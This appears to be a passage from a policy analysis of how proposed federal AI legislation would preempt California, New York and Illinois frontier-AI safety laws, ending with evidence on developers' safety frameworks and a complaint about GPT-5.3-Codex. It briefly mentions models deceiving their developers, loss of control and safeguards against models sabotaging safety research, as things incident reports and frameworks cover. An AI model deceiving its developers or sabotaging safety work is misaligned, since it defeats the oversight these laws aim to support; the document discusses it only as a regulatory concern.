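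The bill would probably preempt state rules against misleading statements, because they regulate what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. Its own rule against such statements covers only transparency reports. If a company published a misleading framework, a state attorney general would therefore have to use general consumer protection law, and might struggle to show that consumers had relied on a document few of them read.

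New York and Illinois could defend their registration systems by arguing that a list of owners and offices has nothing to do with mitigating catastrophic risk, or that filing one is not a "substantive" obligation. The second argument is weak because nearly everything in section 9 is paperwork, so a clause that exempted paperwork would displace almost nothing. The bill also mentions registration by name.

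State whistleblower rules should survive, because section 9 covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer" and not by its employees. Their survival matters because the July bill has no whistleblower protection of its own. An engineer in California could still tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, even if the state could no longer require the company to report it.

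Most surprisingly, section 9 omits safety obligations from the state duties it expressly displaces. If New York revived the rule it dropped from the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, section 9 would not expressly displace it, because the rule does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. New York might then be able to punish a developer for releasing a model that failed a test for bioweapons risk, even though it could not require the developer to disclose how it tests for that risk.

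A developer could reply that the savings clause protects state rules on deployment only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over the release of models, which suggests that Congress expected such obligations to be barred. But an exception to a ban does not normally enlarge the ban. The developer's better reply is that the state rule would be an obstacle to the federal scheme. Under the bill, the organizations that verify the largest developers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a licensed organization approved a model and New York banned it, a court might follow *Geier* and hold the state rule preempted even though the express preemption clause does not mention it.

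### Whether "new" spares the laws already in force

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new" substantive obligations, and the bill does not explain what the obligations must be newer than.

California would argue that "new" means later than the federal act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois had enacted their laws before the House sponsors introduced the bill. On this reading, all three laws would remain unchanged, but section 9 would stop the other 47 states from copying them and New York's new office from adding reporting requirements by rule. The Illinois audit requirement would be a harder case if Congress acted in 2027, because Illinois has already enacted it but it does not apply until January 2028.

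"New" could also mean "in addition to the federal duties." Under that reading, a state could keep or adopt a requirement that matched the federal one. Section 9 would work much like the car-safety clause, which allows identical state standards. The bill would not preempt New York's 72-hour incident deadline for any event that the bill also makes reportable.

The sponsors clearly meant something broader, since Trahan's office named all three laws as targets. The text gives their reading some support, because section 9 forbids states to "enforce" as well as to "adopt", and a state usually enforces a law it already has. The bill's structure also supports it, because Congress would have little reason to create a federal copy of the state systems if it meant to leave those systems in force.

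But courts try to give every word some effect, and "new" has none if section 9 covers existing obligations too. The drafting history also helps the states a little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have barred states from "continuing in effect" the laws it covered, but section 9 does not use those words. A judge might decline to consider a discussion draft that nobody introduced, but would probably give no more weight to a summary from one sponsor's office, which in any case repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations".

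The states therefore have the better argument from the text, although developers have the better one from purpose. Federal courts now tend to put text first, so there is a serious chance that section 9 would not displace its three named targets. Congress could settle the question either way by deleting "new" or by adding a date. The problems described below arise in full only if the sponsors' reading prevails.

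### Developers outside both sets of rules

The federal duties bind only frontier developers, but section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model. A company whose model fell just below the computation threshold would therefore seem to avoid the federal rules and gain protection from state ones.

Section 9 would not displace state risk transparency and audit rules for companies that have no frontier model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from "a frontier developer's" work on "a frontier model", so a company without a frontier model cannot create a catastrophic risk in this sense, however dangerous its model is. New York could, for example, restore its coverage of small models distilled from larger ones and require their developers to publish frameworks.

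The definition does not close the gap for incident reporting, because that part of section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring any link to catastrophic risk. One of its examples refers to "catastrophic harm", a term the bill does not define, but another is the "material failure of a safety mitigation". The bill also gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning that a 2020 federal statute gives "artificial intelligence", which covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

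A hospital might build its own software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and a state law might require developers of such software to tell the health department whenever an error harms a patient. The hospital would be an AI developer under section 9 because it built the software, and the error would be a safety incident involving an AI model. Read literally, the bill would bar the state law even though no federal rule would require the hospital to report anything. A state law on all serious medical errors would survive because it is generally applicable. A rule aimed only at hospitals that use software made by others might also survive.

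Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting issues might extend the preemption to laws on safety problems that AI creates "for patients and consumers". He did not identify the issues, but the incident clause is the most likely source. A court could read the clause narrowly because of its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", but a heading cannot override clear text. It would be safer for Congress to limit the clause to frontier models.

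A different gap affects companies that count as large developers in California but spend too little on AI to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Because such a company has a frontier model, its risks count as catastrophic risks. Section 9 would therefore bar California from requiring the company to have a framework, and the federal act would not require one either. The company would also escape the duties to summarize internal risks, hire an auditor and register.

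Few companies may fit that description now, but the group could grow as training becomes cheaper, and Commerce could enlarge it. If the Under Secretary raised the computation threshold, models below the new line would no longer count as frontier models, and states would regain the power to require disclosures about their risks. If the Under Secretary instead raised the revenue or spending thresholds, more companies would drop out of the large tier, but the states would regain no power. Congress could solve this by displacing a state duty only for developers that have an equivalent federal one.

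### The June draft's line between development and deployment

The June draft would have preempted state laws based on the activity they regulate rather than their subject. For three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. States could still have enforced laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

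According to Roll Call, Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the draft would have preempted not only the three frontier laws but also AB 2013, California's law on training-data documentation, and part of SB 942, its law on marking AI-generated content. The office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Section 9 would leave AB 2013 and SB 942 in place because neither concerns catastrophic risk.

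Bullock thought the draft went further, because he expected courts to look at what a state law does and not just at what it claims to regulate. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. He argued that a chatbot law might similarly count as regulating development if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law and parts of a Texas AI law. He was less sure about state laws on children's use of chatbots.

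Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that Bullock kept dropping the word "model". The draft defined a model as the numerical weights that training produces and distinguished it from the products built around it. Very few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of companies and individuals build products that use them. An Idaho chatbot law, for instance, requires measures such as disclosures and protections for minors, which an operator can implement through filters, account settings and instructions to the model, without retraining it. The Colorado law mostly concerns companies that make decision-making software, and most of those companies do not develop models.

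Out of Control is more convincing about chatbots, since many operators use models they did not train and could not change. But on the draft as a whole, the evidence from Trahan's office supports Bullock. SB 942 requires companies to mark what their systems produce, which sounds like a rule about products. If a lead sponsor's office thought part of that law regulated model development, a court might have found that other state laws did too.

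ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objected to the distinction between developers and deployers, arguing that developers do all the core safety work on a model and that deployers cannot fix a biased or dangerous one. This is overstated, because a deployer can block many harmful requests with a filter, and *Out of Control*'s list of measures for chatbots shows how much a company can do without changing the model's weights. ARI's argument about evidence is stronger. Someone who loses a job because of a biased model may need records of how the developer trained and tested it, which the deployer does not have. A state that could regulate only deployers would have trouble getting those records.

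Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican backer of the draft, said it would set a clear national standard for developing models while preserving states' ability to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft failed that test because it would have displaced California's training-data law without replacing it with a federal duty.

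Section 9 comes closer to passing that test, but it has no expiry date. In the June draft, the preemption and the federal reporting duties would both have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. Carson objected that Section 9 would tie the states' hands permanently. "Permanently" is too strong, since Congress can amend any statute, but the states would have to persuade Congress that the federal system had failed. An expiry date would instead require supporters of preemption to return to Congress and show that the system had worked.

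### The White House framework and the Blackburn draft

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 is four pages long and contains no preemption clause that Congress could enact as written. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes its main request, that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". SB 53 on its own might not count as an undue burden, because it costs a company with more than $500 million in revenue so little. But according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the framework also asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development, and the three frontier laws would be among the first preempted.

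The framework would also reach well beyond frontier models by extending the "undue burden" test to the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticized the test for counting the burden on companies without weighing it against the state's interests. It gave the example of competitors that feed private data into a shared pricing algorithm. The software can coordinate prices at a speed and scale that antitrust law was not built to handle, but a state that wanted a special rule for it would have to answer the argument that setting prices is lawful without AI.

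Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a much longer draft two days earlier. *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* has 17 titles, on subjects from children's online safety to the cost of powering data centers. Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed notably on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

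Blackburn's draft has two sections headed "Preemption". Section 734 is in the title on liability for harm from AI products, and section 1701 is in the general provisions at the end. SB 53's reporting duties are not liability rules, so whether they stay in force would depend on section 1701.

The draft also differs from the House bills in what it offers in exchange for preemption. It would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which is a safety obligation and not just a disclosure duty, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. A state legislator worried about chatbots might accept some preemption in return, but these requirements would do little to address concerns about bioweapons.

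### When state duties would end and federal duties begin

Section 9 has no effective date, so it would normally take effect on the day the president signs it, but most of the federal duties would start later. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the sponsors' reading of "new" prevailed, states could no longer enforce the displaced duties from that day. Commerce would have until 28 August 2027 to open the channels for incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks, register and hire their first auditors. Verification of the largest developers would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed an organization able to take on a client.

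Carson made a similar objection in July, pointing out that preemption would apply immediately, while the market for private verification "will take years to set up". He was right about the mismatch, but verification is not the best example of it. No state requires anyone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so preemption would not remove such a duty in the meantime. The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. In this example, the federal counterpart to that audit would start in March 2028, only two months after the Illinois duty was due to begin.

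The bigger loss would be the framework requirements, because for up to a year no law specific to frontier AI would require a developer to have a framework or follow one it had already published. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online, as several did before SB 53 required it. But a company that had promised outside testing before each release could skip the testing without risking a penalty under SB 53. Transparency reports would be required from the first day, but the only risk assessments they must describe are those made under a framework, so a company that had withdrawn its framework might have none to describe.

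The gap in incident reporting would be narrower than it looks. The bill's duty to tell law enforcement about life-threatening incidents within 24 hours would apply at once. The state laws do not require a company to report stolen weights until someone is hurt, so even without preemption they would not have required a report of a theft in April 2027 that had hurt no one. The main losses would be reports of a model deceiving its developer and of past harm that posed no further danger to life. The gap would last longer if Commerce opened the reporting channel late.

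Section 9 is also unclear about violations from before the signing. Suppose a developer violated its framework in January 2027, while SB 53 was fully in force, and California found out in April, after the bill was signed. Suing then would mean enforcing SB 53 after Congress had barred enforcement, and the bill has no exception for earlier violations or pending cases. Congress could fix this in one sentence, and could close the larger gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

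### The food-labeling precedent

Congress has left a gap like this before. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later, on 29 July, President Obama signed the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which preempted state labeling laws at once and gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write a federal rule. The department published the rule in December 2018, almost five months late, and did not make compliance mandatory until 1 January 2022, almost five and a half years after Vermont's law was preempted.

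The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organization, observes that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a substantive federal rule. The food law did this too, but it left an agency to write the rule, so shoppers got no information from it until the agency acted. The law also let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package, so many shoppers eventually got less than Vermont had required.

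The FRONTIER Act differs from the food labeling law in several ways, some of which favor the Act. Congress left nearly all the details of food labels to the department, including which foods needed them. The FRONTIER Act writes most of its duties into the statute, and its deadlines for frameworks, audits and registration would apply even if Commerce had not finished its rules. Incident reporting is the closest parallel, because it depends on an agency setting up a channel for reports. Food companies also had to redesign packaging for thousands of products, whereas a few AI developers have already written the documents that California requires. That makes a long delay less likely and harder to justify.

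The food law was clearer because it barred states from keeping a labeling requirement in effect, so Vermont could not use the word "new" to argue that its existing requirement survived.

The consequences of delay also differ. Federal regulators continued to oversee food safety while shoppers waited for labels. No comparable federal system exists for frontier models, and a late report of a model deceiving its developer could leave the government too little time to respond.

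## How stronger state laws could survive a federal standard

Congress could set a federal reporting standard without permanently stopping states from going further. It could write the standard as a floor, as Trahan now proposes, let each state decide whether to accept the federal rule in place of its own, or put an expiry date on preemption. These designs are easiest to compare on a single duty, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident.

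Suppose developers must report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, as in the July bill. The table compares only the laws' deadlines, not which incidents they cover. No state applies the 24-hour deadline in the last row to all incidents, but one could.

| State deadline | Federal floor | State may accept the federal rule | Ceiling that expires after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
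| 15 days (California) | Gives way | Developer can file the federal report instead, if the state agrees | Unenforceable for three years |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Unclear, because the two deadlines are equal | Developer can file the federal report instead, if the state agrees | Unenforceable for three years |
| 24 hours (hypothetical) | Survives | State would probably refuse, because the federal deadline is longer | Unenforceable for three years |

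### The November rewrite and the SAFE AI Act outline

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's 19 November summary would make the preemption clause in section 9 a floor, sparing state laws "more protective" than the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that the new version would preempt only "less stringent" state laws. The two descriptions are similar, but a stringent rule doesn't necessarily protect anyone. For example, a state could require developers to file the same incident report in five formats, which would add work without improving safety. The bill's text will have to specify which test applies.

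According to the same Politico report, developers would also have to report more kinds of safety incident. They would face new disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop new models with little human involvement. The three state frontier laws cover it only through their general duties on internal use, so the federal rule could well be stronger in this area.

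Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September he still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan will need him less in a House with a Democratic majority. But with 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, she would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and members who wanted preemption are harder to persuade to support a federal minimum that allows stronger state laws.

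At least one House Republican is open to a federal standard that leaves room for state laws. On the day Trahan released her summary, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

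A federal floor would close some of the gaps in section 9. Companies that count as large developers in California but not under the July bill should still owe the state a safety framework, since any framework requirement is more protective than none. By the same reasoning, state duties should stay in force until the matching federal duties begin, but Congress would be wise to say so in the statute. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a state duty must be compared with the federal duty as enacted, even if the federal duty has not yet taken effect.

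A federal floor might override part of a state law and leave the rest in place, as Utah's HB 286 illustrates. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, Keith reports. A federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports would replace the bill's 15-day deadline. But this year's version would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast, and that part should stand because the July bill has no whistleblower protection. This assumes that a court would compare the two laws one provision at a time. If it compared them as wholes, it might uphold Utah's weaker deadline along with the rest of the law, or strike down the right to sue along with the deadline.

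### Who decides which law is more protective

A state law with a shorter reporting deadline than the federal rule is not clearly stronger if it also covers fewer incidents. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours, but only when stolen model weights have led to an injury, while the federal rule gives developers 72 hours and covers every theft. Two older federal privacy laws also let stronger state laws stand, and they handle this kind of comparison differently.

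**Health privacy.** Federal rules on medical records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) displace a provision of state law only if it is "contrary" to them. A provision is contrary if a hospital or insurer could not comply with both it and the federal rules, or if it would obstruct the federal law's purposes. Even a contrary provision survives if it protects health privacy and is "more stringent" than the federal rules. The regulations list six ways to qualify as more stringent, such as forbidding a disclosure that the federal rules would allow or giving patients greater access to their own records.

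Under a test like this, a court would not have to weigh the 24-hour deadline against the broader federal definition. The two rules are not contrary, because a developer can report an injury to the state on the first day and to Commerce by the third. But California's 15-day deadline would survive for the same reason, even though it is weaker. A HIPAA-style floor would therefore leave more state law in force than Trahan's seems to, and developers would have to file more duplicate reports.

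If Congress wants weaker state laws to give way even where they don't conflict with the federal standard, someone has to decide which laws are weaker. Comparing one provision at a time, as under HIPAA, would still help. The state's 24-hour deadline would survive for thefts that had led to an injury, and the federal rule would cover all other thefts. The state's narrow definition would do no harm, because it would not excuse anyone from the federal report. A court comparing whole laws would have to decide whether fast reports of a few incidents are worth more than slower reports of many, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that.

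HIPAA has an advantage that an AI law would lack: the more protective privacy rule is usually easy to identify, because keeping a record from outsiders usually protects people more than sharing it. Disputes still arise. A Florida law required nursing homes to give a resident's medical records to certain relatives and representatives, including the resident's spouse. In *OPIS Management Resources v. Secretary, Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), a case about residents who had died, a federal appeals court held that HIPAA preempted the Florida law. A widow who suspected neglect might have thought the Florida law was more protective than HIPAA.

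Incident reports raise this problem more often. A state might require developers to publicly announce a theft of weights within a day. That would warn people who could be harmed, but it might also tell other attackers about a weakness the company had not yet fixed. Congress could reduce disputes by following HIPAA's example and listing the features that make an incident rule more protective, such as a shorter deadline, a wider range of incidents or more detail in the report. It would also have to decide how to treat state rules that match the federal one on such features. New York's deadline matches the July bill's, but its reports go to a different office and its attorney general can sue over a late one. Those differences may or may not make the state rule stronger.

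Hospitals get no authoritative answer in advance on whether a state law is more stringent than the federal privacy rule. The Department of Health and Human Services considered issuing advisory opinions on the question but dropped the idea when it finished the rule in 2000. Hospitals' lawyers make the comparison themselves, and courts correct any mistakes when someone sues.

HIPAA also exempts state laws on reporting disease, injury and child abuse from preemption, without requiring anyone to show that they are more stringent. Congress could do the same for state laws on reporting AI incidents. Developers would have to file more than one report, but a state would never have to prove in court that its reporting deadline protected people better than the federal one.

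**Financial privacy.** The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 limits how banks and other financial companies share customers' data. It displaces state laws only where they are inconsistent with it, and a state law that gives any person greater protection does not count as inconsistent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over this role from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), decides whether a state law gives greater protection. Any interested party can petition for a ruling.

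In 2001 the FTC answered a petition from North Dakota, whose law required banks to get customers' consent before sharing their data. The agency found that banks could comply with both the state and federal laws, so it did not need to decide the harder question of which protected customers more. As with HIPAA, that question arises only if the laws conflict.

An agency ruling applies equally to every company and can come before anyone has broken the law, but the outcome depends on who runs the agency. The Commerce Department would be the natural choice for frontier AI because it would receive the reports. But President Trump also told it to list "onerous" state AI laws, so a state might not trust it to judge New York's deadline fairly. Suing would not fully solve this problem. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court said that judges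 must still respect a power that Congress has expressly given to an agency. A clause like the one in Gramm-Leach-Bliley would give an agency such a power.

The Jacobs and Trahan proposals would be safer for states if they let courts decide which state laws survive and required courts to compare state and federal law one provision at a time. Courts would take longer than an agency to rule, and for the first few years companies would have to guess which state requirements still applied.

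A floor in one federal statute also doesn't protect state laws from preemption by another. California passed a financial privacy law in 2003 that let customers stop a bank from sharing their data with its affiliates. Gramm-Leach-Bliley allowed stronger state laws, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately bars state rules on sharing among affiliates. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that this bar displaced part of California's rule. If Congress passed Trahan's floor and later adopted the broad preemption that the White House wants, the floor would not protect state laws from the later statute unless Congress said so.

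### Whether a floor leaves the patchwork in place

MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Rep. Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A federal floor would still allow each state to write its own law, as long as it was stronger than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asked ahead of the 1 December panel whether the CCIA could accept such a floor. Schruers did not rule it out in the remarks Keith reported, but he asked for a consistent national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, which a floor does not guarantee.

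Companies can handle differences between state laws by meeting the strictest deadline everywhere, as they already can under the three frontier laws, and by reporting any event that any state counts as an incident. A federal floor makes this a little easier, because states can then differ from the federal standard only by being stricter.

The approach stops working when one law forbids what another requires. Schruers gave an example from online safety, where companies must verify users' ages but also face limits on collecting or keeping the personal information they would use to do it. The three frontier laws contain no such conflict today. One could arise if, say, one state required developers to publish full audit reports and another barred them from publishing details of their security. A federal floor would not resolve that conflict, since both laws might be more protective than the federal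 act. Congress would have to set a single rule for that subject.

Following the strictest rule also gives a lot of power to whichever state writes it. If one small state required a report within two hours, every large developer would probably build its procedures around that deadline, even though the other 49 states had no say in it. The reports might contain too little information to be useful. Congress could prevent this by limiting how far a state may go, for instance by letting states shorten the deadline to no less than 24 hours. This would still be a ceiling, but a much higher one than section 9 would impose.

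According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of the CCIA's $600 billion estimate is extra tax revenue that the association's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore does not show what a floor would cost developers.

The political objection to a floor is stronger than the practical one. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, which would have frozen state laws on model development. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and would override some state laws on risk disclosure,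 outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those are roughly the three subjects in section 9. At least some of the industry, then, will accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. A floor keeps the duties and takes away most of the relief, so companies that backed that exchange may well oppose it.

### Letting a state accept the federal rule

States have themselves tried to reduce the duplicate reports that a patchwork of laws creates. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved.

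1. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard tells the office so.
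3. From then on, the developer complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. It can withdraw and return to the state rule.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has violated California law.
5. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, for instance because an agency has weakened it, the office must revoke the designation.

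New York and Illinois also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule that the state accepts. In all three states, this option covers only incident reports, so a developer would still owe the state its framework, transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

The July bill's incident rule would have a good chance of qualifying in California. It sets a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and covers stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. The main doubt is that a developer could read the bill as excusing it from reporting a life-threatening incident to Commerce once it had told the police. But California's own 24-hour rule also allows a report to the police, so the difference may be small.

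The June draft's 15-day deadline matched California's, but New York and Illinois could reasonably have refused to treat it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. Each state decides this for itself, whereas the courts decide under HIPAA and a federal agency decides under Gramm-Leach-Bliley.

If California accepted the federal rule, reports would go to the federal government instead, and the state might learn of an incident late or not at all. The July bill would partly address this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports, if Commerce issues the necessary regulations. In return, California would keep the power to punish violations, even when a federal administration preferred to ignore them. The maximum penalty would still be $1 million and apply only to large developers.

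Because a guidance document can qualify, California would not have to wait for Congress. This could matter because, according to Keith, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. If a federal agency published a voluntary template for incident reports with a 72-hour deadline, California could designate it. California law would then require any developer that chose the template to follow it, even though the federal government had made it optional.

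Equivalence, under which a state accepts a federal report in place of its own, works well with a federal floor, which sets minimum requirements that states may exceed. New York could keep a stronger incident-reporting rule but accept the federal report whenever its own rule added too little to justify a second filing. Congress could encourage this by requiring the Commerce Department to send reports to any state that accepts them. Equivalence cannot protect a state law that Congress has preempted, because the state would have no requirement left to waive.

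### Putting an expiry date on preemption

An expiry date gives industry the ceiling it wants, but only temporarily. Under the June draft, the freeze on state laws would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Saxena. New York could not have enforced its 72-hour deadline during that time. If the legislature had left the law on the books, the state could have resumed enforcing it when the freeze ended, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

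The argument for an expiry date is that it forces Congress to return to the subject. A permanent ceiling can outlast the reasons for it because the votes to repeal it are hard to assemble. With an expiry date, supporters of preemption have to find the votes to renew it. The June draft went further by ending its federal reporting duties at the same time. If Congress had then failed to act, developers would have lost their protection from state laws, and people in states without a frontier law would have lost the federal reports. This would have given both sides a reason to negotiate, but the arrangement is risky because Congress often misses its own deadlines.

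Congress has used temporary preemption before, and the results should make states cautious. In 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred most new state taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 Congress added limits on state law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but allowed states to pass stronger laws from the start of 2004. The expiry date led Congress to revisit the limits, as intended, but in December 2003 it made them permanent. In exchange, the 2003 act gave consumers free annual credit reports and new protections against identity theft.

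Fiefia objects that even the first three years are too long, saying at the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith reports the remark as a criticism of the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year term comes from the June draft, and section 9 of the July bill has no end date. Fiefia's objection therefore applies more strongly to the bill as introduced.

The short history of state frontier laws supports him. California, New York and Illinois enacted their original laws within about nine months of one another, between September 2025 and July 2026. In that time, the standard deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added annual audits. A three-year freeze would have lasted almost four times as long as that period. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complained that the June draft would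 stop state lawmakers from "addressing emerging AI harms in an era of fast-moving technology".

A shorter term would meet this objection but leave Congress less evidence for judging the federal system. Under the July bill, developers would not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until at least a year after enactment. A one-year freeze would end just as the first frameworks came due, so Congress would have almost no evidence. A three-year freeze would give it about two years of frameworks and perhaps two rounds of audits.

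## What reporting duties have shown in practice

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is still the only frontier law in force in the United States, so nearly all the American evidence on mandatory reporting comes from its first eleven months. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management or actual harm. By December, the evidence had grown to include revised frameworks, a public accusation that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

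### The frameworks developers have published

Safety frameworks existed before SB 53. Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some then wrote new documents for California. Anthropic released its version on 19 December 2025 and announced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

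*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable test.

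A low score does not mean a company violated SB 53, which requires much less than these criteria do. The study also graded what companies had written rather than what they did. But it found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them, and keeping them is the main thing SB 53 makes enforceable.

Companies can also change their commitments, as long as they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

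Companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and readers could not have identified 252 of them (64%) from the accounts. Companies had mentioned the general type of commitment for 134 of the 252 and omitted the other 118 entirely. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies left 70% of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

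Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to refer to substantial acceleration compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The revised threshold refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

SB 53 has not produced a visible improvement. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu coded the documents with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes weakened the documents.

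xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. The latest, completed in June 2026, made 44 material changes by Zhu's count, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. SB 53 was in force by then, so xAI owed the public a justification if the revision as a whole was a "material modification", a term the act does not define. Zhu's count does not prove a violation, because it applies to individual commitments and the statute applies to the whole framework. But this duty should be among the easiest for California to check, because the justification has to be public.

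Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic published such a copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes. The Commerce Department could perhaps require such a list under the FRONTIER Act, which directs it to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

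According to Zhu, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader series of scorecards, found that developers had become less transparent after an initial improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also compared developers that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI with those that had not. It concluded that the code had made minimal difference so far, partly because the EU was not yet enforcing penalties. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it provides only a baseline for judging the California law.

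### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in the law's second month. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high", a level none of its earlier models had reached. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

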